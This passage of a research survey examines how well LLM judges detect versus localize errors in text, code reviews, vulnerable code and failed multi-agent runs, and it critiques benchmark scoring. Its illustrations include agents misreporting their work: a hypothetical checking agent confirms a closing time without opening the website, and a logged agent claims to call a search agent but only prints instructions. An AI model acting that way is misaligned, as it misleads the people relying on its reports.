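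*JuICE* (2026) covers errors that depend on local knowledge. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh checked 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice. One Indonesian story describes jasmine as a pleasant smell in the city, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a span F1 of 0.51, even though a span counted as a match with an IoU of only 0.2.

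Judges did not do much better when they only had to say whether a sentence contained an error than when they had to mark the error's span. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 for sentences was 0.57, GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 on both tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower for sentences (0.37) than for spans (0.44). The main difficulty is therefore noticing the errors. Some judges' scores may be too high, because earlier Gemini and GPT models had suggested candidate errors for the reference. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted without those suggestions.

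Planted errors can make models seem better at locating errors than they are. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to mark wrong words in image captions averaging over 200 words. On real errors by Gemini 3 Pro, no model had a token F1 above 0.13. On planted errors in the same captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.66, even though the benchmark excluded planted errors that a model could detect without seeing the image. This may be because the real errors are details that a strong vision model had already misread, so other models may misread them too.

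### When judges cite the right passage

In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), judges located errors almost perfectly once they had detected them. The researchers had a model change one fact wherever it appeared in the source passages. For example, it changed a basketball league's attendance growth from 48% to 35%. Three models then answered questions from the altered passages, and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the answers against the originals without knowing what had changed. A judge that flagged an error also had to cite the passage that showed it.

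Between 94.0% and 98.5% of these citations were to a passage that Selvam and Ghosh had altered, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The judges were worse at detection, catching between 78% and 91% of the answers that repeated the false claim.

Several features of the task make the error easy to locate. The false claim is central to the answer, because the researchers chose facts that would change the answer. The original passages contradict it directly, and nothing else in the answer has to depend on it. A judge that compares "35%" with a passage that has "48%" finds the passage and the error at the same time, so a judge that correctly detects the error can usually locate it too.

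The scoring is also generous. The judge has to locate a passage in the source rather than a span in the answer, and citing any altered passage counts as correct. In 192 of the 300 records, the fact appeared in more than one passage. The underlying dataset has about 15 passages per question, and the researchers altered three on average, so a random citation would be right about a fifth of the time.

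The judges also had to state the wrong claim in their own words, and their statements contained the false value in only 71.0% to 83.6% of cases. Selvam and Ghosh attribute the lower figure to paraphrasing, which is plausible, but it means the study is a better test of how well judges locate errors in the source than in the answer.

### Omissions

Some answers are wrong because of what they leave out. Suppose a user asks for upcoming events, the tool returns two, and the answer includes only one. Every word of the answer is supported, so there is nothing to mark. Ivanov and colleagues call this undergeneration. A token classifier like ModernBERT cannot flag it because it only outputs a label for each token.

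Prompted judges can name the type of error without marking any text, but they did poorly on omissions, with F1 scores of 57.2 for GPT-4o, 58.1 for Kimi 2.6 and 37.8 for GPT-5.4-mini. If Ivanov and colleagues calculated these scores like the others, flagging every answer would have scored 33.5. The two trained Qwen models scored 90.1 and 93.3, although the paper's text describes their performance as weak. Models can evidently learn to detect an error that has no location, at least when the omissions in training and testing come from the same process.

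A judge can find an unsupported claim by going through the answer and looking for support in the source, but to find an omission it has to go through the source and decide what the user needed. For example, someone who asks for tomorrow's forecast probably wants to know about rain but doesn't need the coordinates of the weather station. The people who checked the ToolHACE labels sometimes disagreed about what the user needed. When an answer confirmed that a request had succeeded, for instance, some thought it should also have repeated the settings the user had asked for.

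Judges raise false alarms about missing information and also overlook real omissions. In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' study, reports of missing information were among the most common false alarms, although the models had been instructed to check only what the summary contained. In *JuICE*, where missing context did count as an error, the six best judges found only 19% to 31% of such cases. The annotators had highlighted some words for each omission, but their choice must have been partly arbitrary, so a judge that detected the same omission could have marked a different sentence and received no credit.

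Information that an answer should have included can still be located in the source, so a judge could go further than the "missing" tag used in translation and name the missing item. For some of the planted omissions in ToolHACE, a list of the missing items should even be available, because the model that wrote them was prompted to list what it had left out. But judges on the benchmark only have to report the type of error and any wrong spans, so a judge that correctly reports an omission gets full credit even if it has misidentified the missing item.

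## Pointing to defects in code

An AI code reviewer usually works on a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code. It receives the request's title, its description and the diff, which lists the lines removed and added. Some reviewers also get the surrounding files, or can search the whole repository and run the code. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* that most tools return a summary comment or comments attached to particular lines. Some tools first filter out likely false alarms or rank the comments by severity.

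Code reviewers usually write comments without giving a separate verdict on whether the code has a defect. A reviewer that makes no comments has found nothing wrong, but a comment may be about anything from a crash to an unclear variable name. So to score a review, researchers have to decide whether any of its comments refers to a known defect.

### Matching comments to defects

Suppose a restaurant's software splits a bill equally, and a developer changes it so that children don't pay:

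```
  1  def price_per_guest(total, guests):
- 2      return total / len(guests)
+ 2      paying = [g for g in guests if not g.is_child]
+ 3      share = total / len(paying)
+ 4      return round(share, 2)
```

If every guest is a child, the list of paying guests is empty, and the program crashes on line 3 because it divides by zero. Reviewer A comments on line 2: "If all the guests are children, this list is empty and the function crashes." Reviewer B comments on line 3: "This division drops the cents." B is wrong, because this kind of division keeps fractions. If the benchmark places the defect on line 3, the two comments score as follows:

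| Matching rule | A: right problem, line 2 | B: wrong problem, line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The lines overlap | No match | Match |
| An LLM judge finds the same meaning | Match | No match |
| The lines overlap and the meaning is the same | No match | No match |
| A fix based on the comment passes a test | Match | No match |

The line rule credits the useless comment but not the useful one. It also depends on a convention, since line 2 is arguably as good a place for the comment as line 3. A reviewer could avoid the problem by attaching every comment to the whole function, but then a match would give little information about where the defect is.

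Older benchmarks compare a comment's wording with that of a human reviewer's comment. In an example from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, a person and OpenAI's Codex both warn that a function will crash on the same malformed input. The two comments score 0 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and 55 on a measure that compares numerical representations of their meaning. An LLM judge is less affected by differences in wording, but its decision can change with the prompt.

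Their own benchmark uses the last rule in the table. A coding agent revises the code according to the AI's review, and a program runs a hidden test based on the human reviewer's comment. This also tests whether the AI suggested the right correction. In one case, the human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit and asked for a field without one. Claude Code objected to the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. An LLM judge counted this as a match, but the revised code failed the test. The four tools in the study together solved about 40% of the tasks.

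*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 papers and found that few benchmarks run the code. Most of the results below therefore depend on matching lines, meanings or both.

### How many known defects reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Nutanix, contains 584 pull requests, each with one known defect. The team started with bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. For each bug, they took the lines that the fix changed and found the earlier pull request that had last modified them. The reviewer must find the bug in that earlier pull request, and succeeds if an LLM judge decides that at least one of its comments identifies the bug or relates to it. The judge sees the comment's line number, but its instructions don't require the line to be correct.

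Pereira and colleagues tested nine reviewers on 174 of the pull requests, from a set of bugs that people had validated. Eight saw only the diff and couldn't run anything. The best two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with rounds of self-criticism, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that measured only usefulness would have overestimated how well Gemini finds bugs.

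Newer reviewers with access to the repository can do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 open-source pull requests with bugs that developers later confirmed. The agents could explore the code and run it. Claude Opus 5 described the known bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Agents did much worse on 800 further tasks from one company's private code, where more of the bugs were impossible to infer from the diff alone.

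Part of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from how the researchers built them. The last pull request to change a faulty line may have only reorganized the code without introducing the fault. When Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 links between faults and pull requests, only 736 passed. *CR-Bench-v2* requires the faulty lines to lead back to a single pull request, but that pull request could also have only reorganized the code, so some of the benchmark's pull requests may not contain the bug that the reviewer has to find.

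Both percentages combine detection with part of localization and explanation, because a reviewer that correctly detects that there is a problem but describes the wrong one gets no credit.

More context doesn't always help. For *SWE-PRBench* (2026), the independent researcher Deepak Kumar collected 350 pull requests with comments by human reviewers and tested eight models on 100 of them. In the first of three context settings, the models saw the diff and a summary. The second added code from the surrounding files, and the third also added outlines of the tests. With only the diff and summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that the reviewers had raised.

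All eight models scored lower overall in the second setting than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.135. These scores combine several measures, including a penalty for invented problems, so they are not shares of issues found. The drop was largest for issues that require understanding the surrounding code, where the extra material should have helped. Two of the models improved slightly from the second setting to the third, although Kumar describes a steady decline across all three.

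The settings differ by only about 500 tokens (2,000 versus 2,500), so the experiment shows that a small amount of extra code can distract a model, but it is weak evidence about agents that search a repository for relevant code.

### The right line for the wrong reason

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for both location and meaning. The researchers, from Nanjing University, Southern Cross University and Alibaba, assembled 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests. Of these comments, 391 cover issues that people raised in the original reviews, and models generated the other 1,114. Eighty software engineers checked all 1,505.

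A comment is "line correct" if its lines overlap those of a reference comment. It is "semantically correct" if an LLM judge also decides that both raise the same concern. The first two columns of numbers show the share of reference comments that each reviewer matched. The last two are calculated from the published scores:

| Reviewer | Right lines | Right lines and problem | Line matches with the right problem | Comments per pull request |
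|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9% | 47.1% | 64% | about 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 42.9% | 58% | about 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% | 36.5% | 50% | about 49 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 58.3% | 27.4% | 47% | about 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.2% | 27.6% | 55% | about 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent | 13.2% | 10.1% | 77% | about 2 |

The first five reviewers processed each block of changes separately, without extra context. Between a third and a half of their line matches were for the wrong reason, like B's comment about the cents. When a reviewer leaves 50 comments on a pull request, many will land on a line that also has a different problem. A reviewer that attached a meaningless comment to every block of changes would score 100% for right lines, so the five reviewers' high scores are weak evidence that a model can locate defects.

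Claude wrote far fewer comments as an agent than when it reviewed each block separately, and those that matched the line of a reference comment more often raised the right problem. About 40% of all the agent's comments were semantically correct, compared with 9% when Claude reviewed blocks separately. However, the agent matched only a tenth of the reference comments. One likely reason is that it was instructed to ignore style and anything uncertain, while 626 of the 1,505 reference comments are about readability and maintenance. Five of the tested models also helped to generate the reference comments, which may favour them.

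### False alarms on clean changes

A study by researchers at Meta and Concordia University comes closer to measuring detection and localization separately on the same material. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) presents Spotlight, which picks out the few regions of a diff that most need human attention. A model proposes risky regions in one pass and rejects the unconvincing ones in a second, and the system ranks the rest by severity. The team compared Spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both.

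The test set has 298 diffs that developers wrote with AI assistants. Human reviewers found at least one real issue in 208 of them. The other 90 count as clean because they are final versions in which the developer had already dealt with the reviewers' complaints. For detection, the system has to flag the flawed diffs but not the clean ones. For localization, at least one of its top five findings must be at the location of a real defect.

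| System | Flawed diffs flagged | Flawed diffs with a defect located | Located, as a share of flagged | Clean diffs flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reviewer | 23.9% | 3.0% | 13% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 58.2% | 9.8% | 17% | 38% |

Spotlight located a defect 3.3 times as often as the existing reviewer, but the counts are small: about 20 diffs compared with 6. Most of the improvement came from flagging 2.4 times as many flawed diffs. Among the diffs each system flagged, Spotlight's rate of locating a defect was only about a third higher.

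The last column in the table is estimated from the difference between the scores for flawed diffs and for all diffs, assuming that the detection score is the share of diffs judged correctly. Maddila and colleagues write that both systems handle clean diffs well, but on this estimate Spotlight raised a false alarm on more than a third of them. Its balanced accuracy would be about 60%, almost the same as the existing reviewer's. Spotlight may therefore flag diffs more readily without being much better at telling flawed ones from clean ones. The published precision scores also suggest that Spotlight raises more false alarms than the existing reviewer, but by a smaller margin.

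False alarms also inflate the gap between detection and localization. Spotlight flags 38% of clean diffs, so it will flag some flawed diffs without noticing the defect. Suppose that when it misses the defect in a flawed diff, it still flags the diff 38% of the time. It would then have noticed the defect in about 33% of flawed diffs, not the 58% it flagged. False alarms would account for about half of the 48-point gap, but 33% is still far more than the 9.8% of defects it located. For the existing reviewer, the same calculation gives 20% noticed, compared with 3% located, so false alarms explain little of its gap.

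Some of the remaining difference may be due to the systems finding problems that aren't in the answer key. The key contains only issues that human reviewers raised, and, as in translation, they probably missed some. AI reviewers also tend to comment on different things than humans do. In a sample of 2,000 comments by Meta's existing reviewer, 31% were about best practices and standards, compared with 7% of human comments. If a system complains about style on a diff with a serious bug, the complaint counts as successful detection but not localization.

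### Vulnerable functions and lines

Security researchers have studied detection and localization in code for longer, though they have often studied only detection. According to *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025), most proposed detectors output only whether the code contains a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could exploit. *X-LocVul* (2026) cites work showing that success at detecting vulnerable functions doesn't guarantee reliable localization within them.

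Models can also be better at locating defects than at detecting them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tests the same models on both tasks in seven programming languages. For detection, the model decides whether a function is vulnerable, and about half of the functions are. For localization, the model is told in the prompt that the function is vulnerable and has to identify the lines responsible.

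| Model | Detection accuracy | Vulnerable functions flagged | Clean functions flagged | Line F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 50.4% | 43% | 43% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o, trained on the task, with examples | 72.0% | 67% | 23% | 0.664 |
| CodeT5P, trained on the task | 60.4% | 95% | 75% | 0.484 |
| Flagging everything | 50.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.052 |

Without training, GPT-4o did no better than chance at deciding whether a function was vulnerable. But when told that there was a vulnerability, it identified the responsible lines far better than a rule that flags every line. The two scores are on different scales, but balanced accuracy allows a rough comparison because guessing gets 50% on either task. By that measure, GPT-4o scored 50% for functions and 78% for lines before training, and 72% and 81% after.

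A model can evidently recognize the kind of line that might contain a vulnerability without being able to tell whether a particular line does. For example, a line that copies data into memory looks suspicious in any function, but it is only dangerous if the program hasn't checked the size of the data.

The examples in the prompt may also have made localization easier. They were the training functions most similar to the one under test, so GPT-4o could have learned from them which kinds of lines the dataset usually marks. Without them, its line F1 was only 0.331. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may be much better at detection.

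The line scores don't account for false alarms, because every function in that test is vulnerable. Suppose a company scans 1,000 functions, of which ten are vulnerable. At the rates in the table, the trained version of GPT-4o would flag about seven of the ten and 230 clean functions. It might then mark the right lines in most of the seven, but a developer would first have to find those seven among 237 warnings.

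### When a test has already failed

If a test of the restaurant's software enters two children and the program crashes, the code is already known to be flawed. The judge can't raise a false alarm about a sound program and only has to find the cause, a task software engineers call fault localization. The same applies to the log of a coding agent whose run is known to have failed.

The failure also gives evidence of where the defect is. When a program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the line each had reached. For the restaurant's software, the trace would point to line 3, but the cause may still be elsewhere. A developer might decide that the function should handle a party of children, or that another part of the program should never have called it to split their bill.

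*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 50 vulnerabilities in real projects, giving it crash locations and stack traces. The agent's best scores were 58.0% for detection and 54.8% for line-level localization. Since the agent knew that each program had crashed, "detection" here presumably means finding the vulnerable part of the code. Both scores would then measure localization at different levels of detail, which may be why they are so close.

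*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) finds that a written bug report also makes models much more accurate at locating the faulty lines in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Models do worse when a file has more faulty lines. On a simpler benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded within ten attempts for 77% of the files with a single faulty line. In Defects4J files with four or more, models almost never found every faulty line, even with a bug report. They could often find some of the lines, which may be enough to show a developer where to start.

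A reviewer that can run code could create the same situation for itself by writing a failing test. But the agents in Yang and colleagues' study spent most of their time reading and searching, and Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

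## Finding the step where an AI agent went wrong

In failure attribution, a judge reads the log of a failed run and names the decisive step and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Suppose a team of agents has to find out when a museum closes on 24 December:

1. The planner asks the search agent for the closing time.
2. The search agent opens the page with the regular opening hours and reports 6 p.m.
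3. The planner asks the checking agent to confirm this on the museum's website.
4. The checking agent confirms it without opening the website.
5. The planner answers "6 p.m."

The museum actually closes at 2 p.m. that day. The search agent made the first mistake, but the checking agent could still have kept the run from failing.

Most benchmarks for this task contain only failed runs, and the judge is told that each run failed. These benchmarks therefore measure how well a judge locates errors, but not how well it detects them. Identifying the agent that made the error is a coarser form of localization than identifying the step, because a judge that picks the wrong step may still pick one by the right agent.

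### Who&When and its three prompts

Who&When has 126 short logs, averaging about 9 steps, from teams of agents that a program assembled for each task. Its 58 long logs average about 52 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is step 2 in the museum example.

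They prompted judges in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake. These are GPT-4o's scores when it also had the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent (short, long) | Right step (short, long) |
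|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1%, 12.0% | 19.1%, 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3%, 55.2% | 12.5%, 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2%, 34.5% | 25.5%, 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1%, 51.7% | 24.0%, 6.9% |

The all-at-once method identified the right agent most often but the right step least often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole log to compare the agents, but has trouble picking out one detail from a long text. They also combined the two methods on the long logs. The judge first named an agent from the whole log, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy to 12.3% but required more computation.

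On the long logs, 43% of the all-at-once answers were within five steps of the right step, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method. That 11-step window covers about a fifth of an average long log, so some answers could fall within it by chance. In other cases, the judge may have found roughly the right place and miscounted the steps.

### Current scores

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these scores on Who&When:

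| Judge | Right agent (short, long) | Right step (short, long) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62%, 57% | 51%, 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65%, 68% | 52%, 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57%, 68% | 43%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62%, 79% | 46%, 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67%, 82% | 51%, 36% |

The paper is mainly about small open models, whose internal activity contains more information about which step went wrong than their answers do. The test sets were small. The percentages are consistent with 63 short logs and 28 long ones, which would mean that Opus 5 found the faulty step in 10 of the long logs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7. This difference is too small to rank the two models.

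In 82% of the long logs, Opus 5 correctly named the agent that caused the failure, but it named the step responsible in only 36%.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on all 126 short logs with the all-at-once method. The best eight found the decisive step in 33.3% to 45.2% of the logs. GPT-5.5 came first, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. In separate runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%, close to the results of Zheng and colleagues. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

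GPT-4o scored 12.5% with the all-at-once method. That is below the 19.1% for random choice in Zhang and colleagues' table, but slightly above the 11.9% that *CatchBench* gives for random choice on the same logs. Whether GPT-4o did worse than chance therefore depends on how the researchers calculated chance.

The method can matter more than the model. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 184 logs. With the all-at-once method, it found the right step in 40% of the short logs but only 3% of the long ones. With RAFFLES, which examines a log over several rounds, it scored 48% and 36%. With CoLFA, their own method, it scored 52% and 33%. CoLFA works backwards from the final answer, selecting earlier steps that handed over work or contain the same names and numbers. The judge then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline.

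The 3% accuracy on long logs is suspicious because all three models that Luo and colleagues tested with the all-at-once method got exactly 2 of the 58 right, even though their scores on the short logs ranged from 13% to 40%. All three also named the right agent in more than half of the long logs. A problem with counting or numbering the steps would explain these results better than all three models being equally bad at judging.

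Longer logs remain hard even with better methods. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, the best method found the exact step in 24% of cases and came within five steps in 36%. Luo and colleagues used smaller models for this test, so stronger ones might do better.

### When the last step is usually the answer

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Naagarajan and Streif, proposes correcting localization scores with a content-blind baseline. For each benchmark, they score three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle one, and always name the last. Then they calculate

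positional lift = accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the best position rule

To avoid favouring the rules, Naagarajan and Streif also choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half.

SILENT-Bench is a collection of runs built from τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Many of the failures are silent, meaning that the agent stops before it has finished, no error message appears, and the customer gets a polite reply. In one run, the agent looked up a customer's details and then passed the case to a human without making the required change to the reservation.

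To find the decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif make the correct changes in a fresh copy of the database to get the state it should end up in. They then look for the agent's earliest change after which the correct changes can no longer produce that state. If there is no such change, the agent could have completed the task at any time, so they label the point where it gave up, which is usually the last step. In the reservation example, that point is the transfer to a human.

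The table compares the best position rule with a method that uses the content of the run, either a GPT-4o judge or a method based on the agent's internal activity. The lifts come from unrounded scores.

| Failed runs | Number | Best position rule | Method using the content | Positional lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, shop | 110 | last, 96% | 12% | −85 points |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | last, 88% | 53% | −35 |
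| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | last, 67% | 31% | −36 |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | last, 41% | 44% | +4 |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | last, 15% | 32% | +17 |
| Who&When, short | 126 | first, 16% | 30% | +14 |
| Who&When, long | 58 | last, 12% | 17% | +5 |

For the Llama agents, always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, which is better than every method in the comparison. This results from how the researchers labelled the runs. In a larger set of 596 failures by the smaller Llama model, they could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 (11% overall, 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop). For the other 530, the label is the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule fell to nearly the level of random guessing.

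A negative lift therefore doesn't show that a judge misunderstood the run. GPT-4o tended to pick an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up, and the early cause may be just as useful to a developer. When Naagarajan and Streif told a second judge, Mistral-Small-24B, which convention the labels followed, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller Llama model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger one's. At least on the smaller model's runs, most of its errors came from using a different definition of the decisive step. It still did slightly worse there than the rule of always naming the last step, but that rule scores 88%, which leaves a judge little room to do better.

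### What this does to published scores

Some of the Who&When results look weaker after the correction. On the long logs, GPT-4o's best step accuracy with any of Zhang and colleagues' three prompts was 8.8%, below the 12% for always naming the last step. Their combined method reached 12.3% and the reasoning model o1 reached 13.8%, so neither was clearly better than that rule. The newer models do better. If the position rules do about as well on Zheng and colleagues' smaller test sets as on the full benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol has a lift of about 35 points on short logs and 13 on long ones, and Opus 5 has about 35 and 24. The lifts on long logs are uncertain because there were only 28 long logs.

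Naagarajan and Streif also made 30 comparisons between a method and its position rule across several benchmarks. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only six methods were clearly better than the rule. All six were judges of mathematics on ProcessBench, where position rules do little better than chance. None of the methods they ran on agent logs was clearly better, although several systems published by other groups did much better than the best position rule on Who&When.

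Always naming the first step can locate errors better than always naming the last. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers AI systems doing scientific research, 68.1% of first errors are in the first step, and always naming the last step scores 0%. The paper attributes the high share of first-step errors partly to the software around the agent, which usually makes the first real action a tool call.

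Positional lift doesn't catch every shortcut. In the text-game runs that Xu and Gao audited, the position of the planted error varied, so a rule that named the final or the second-to-last step was right in only 2 of the 311 runs. But the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the error, so a model could locate the error by finding where the reasoning ended. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Both models would have had almost perfect positional lift.

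Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The smaller trained model lost about 98 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The trained judges had evidently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. A team that trained a judge on such labels could get excellent benchmark scores but poor results on its own logs.

Scores for naming the responsible agents have a similar weakness. On Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent gave an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

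### Detecting silent failures

SILENT-Bench also includes successful runs, so it can test detection. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B, without giving it any examples, whether each of 660 runs had failed. It answered yes for 99% of them, although 64 had succeeded. They then ranked the runs by the probability of failure it assigned, which gave an AUC of 0.433 (95% interval 0.358 to 0.501), no better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Ranking the runs by their number of steps gave an AUC of 0.716.

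The judge could read the whole conversation, but success depended on the database. A polite transfer to a human may be a failure in one run and the right outcome in another, because some tasks require no change to the database. The judge was one fairly small model with one prompt. Naagarajan and Streif cite similar work by Laksh Advani, in which no combination of five judges and five prompts had an AUC above 0.65 on a related benchmark.

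Detecting errors can be harder in agent logs than in mathematical solutions, because a wrong step in a proof appears in the text, whereas an unfinished task may leave a log that looks normal. Judges on Who&When are told that the run failed, so their scores don't show how well they would detect failures in a mix of successful and failed runs.

### Logs with several errors

The museum log contains two mistakes, and real logs often contain more. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with software debugging experience mark every error in 148 logs of agents answering research questions or fixing software. They found 841 errors, or nearly six per log, and recorded the location, category, evidence and severity of each. In one case, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the instructions for the search.

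A judge on TRAIL has to list the errors and give each one's location and category. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on joint accuracy, which requires both the location and the category to be right. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents Sauron, a system that investigates each log over several sessions and requests only limited parts of it at a time. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the larger part of TRAIL, Sauron scored 18 points higher on location and 19 points higher on joint accuracy than the better of two simpler methods using the same model, but it cost two to three times as much.

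Naagarajan and Streif checked 143 of the TRAIL logs and found that 81% had errors in more than one place, with an average of four. A benchmark that accepted only one of these places would mark a judge wrong for correctly naming any of the others.

The task is still hard when judges can mark several errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides the logs of research agents into sections and asks judges to mark every section that contains an error. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 33.9% and identified the first error in 14.9% of the logs. On the harder logs, about half of the sections it marked contained errors, but it found less than a quarter of the errors and identified the first one in only 5% of logs.

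### Showing the judge more of the run

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but omit some of what it received, such as its instructions and some of the messages it was answering. In the museum example, if the planner had asked only for "the closing time" and left out the date, the fault might be the planner's rather than the search agent's.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these logs. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records of inputs, outputs, tool use and the system's design. An agent-based judge found the right step in 30% of cases when it could look through the full records, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent rose from 54% to 66%. The paper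 reports the gain in step accuracy as 76%, which is relative to the lower score, and the absolute gain is 13 points.

TraceElephant also includes the original systems, so a judge can rerun part of a failed run to test a suspected error. Rerunning raised step accuracy by another three points, to 33.3%, but hardly changed agent accuracy.

But more text can also make a judge less accurate. For the multi-agent runs in LongRCA, CoLFA gave its judges about 40% as much text as the complete logs. When Luo and colleagues gave the judges the full text instead, accuracy across LongRCA fell by about four points. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because they removed information that the judge needed, while CoLFA mostly removes repetition and unrelated steps.

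### Whether there is one right step

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently from Who&When, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account which agents were responsible for catching mistakes. In the museum example, the checking agent could still have corrected the closing time after step 2, so the decisive step is step 4 under their definition and step 2 under Who&When's. A judge could therefore understand the failure completely and still get the answer wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

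Experts also disagree when they have the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts that they start by writing code, so the two place the failure at different steps.

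As in translation, some of these disagreements may come from oversights rather than differences of opinion. The experts for Who&When and TraceElephant discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, which can correct oversights but also hides real differences.

In and colleagues keep every expert's marks and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. They have a judge answer three times and rank the steps by how often it chose them. The score, called nDCG, measures how well the two rankings match, with the most weight on the top steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed a single right answer, not because the models lacked ability.

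That conclusion goes too far. They didn't score the same answers against a single label, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the new measure from that of newer models. Partial credit also makes the scores look higher. After correction for chance, Claude's scores are about 0.69 on short logs and 0.36 on long ones, so performance still drops sharply on longer logs. Disputed labels probably explain some of the low scores on Who&When, but long logs are difficult for judges even when several answers can earn credit.

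How often a failure has one decisive step also depends on the agent and the task. Using replay, Naagarajan and Streif confirmed a point of no return in 87% of 199 failures by GPT-4.1 on a telecommunications task, but in none of the 30 airline failures by a Mistral agent. A judge's step accuracy therefore means much more for the GPT-4.1 failures than for the Mistral failures, where the choice of which step to label would be a matter of convention.

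## Why the verdict and the location come apart

Disputed labels and strict matching rules account for part of the gap between detection and localization. But judges also misplace errors whose position is clear, and there are four plausible explanations. Each makes a prediction that an experiment can check:

- The judge solves the task itself and compares answers. A worked solution should then help it locate the error, because it could compare steps as well.
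- The judge has information about the location but doesn't report it. Its internal activity should then indicate the location more accurately than its answers do.
- An error makes later steps look wrong too. Most of the judge's wrong locations should then come after the true one.
- Surface features, such as length or repeated backtracking, suggest that an output is poor. They should then predict whether it contains an error without pointing to any part of it.

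### Comparing answers instead of steps

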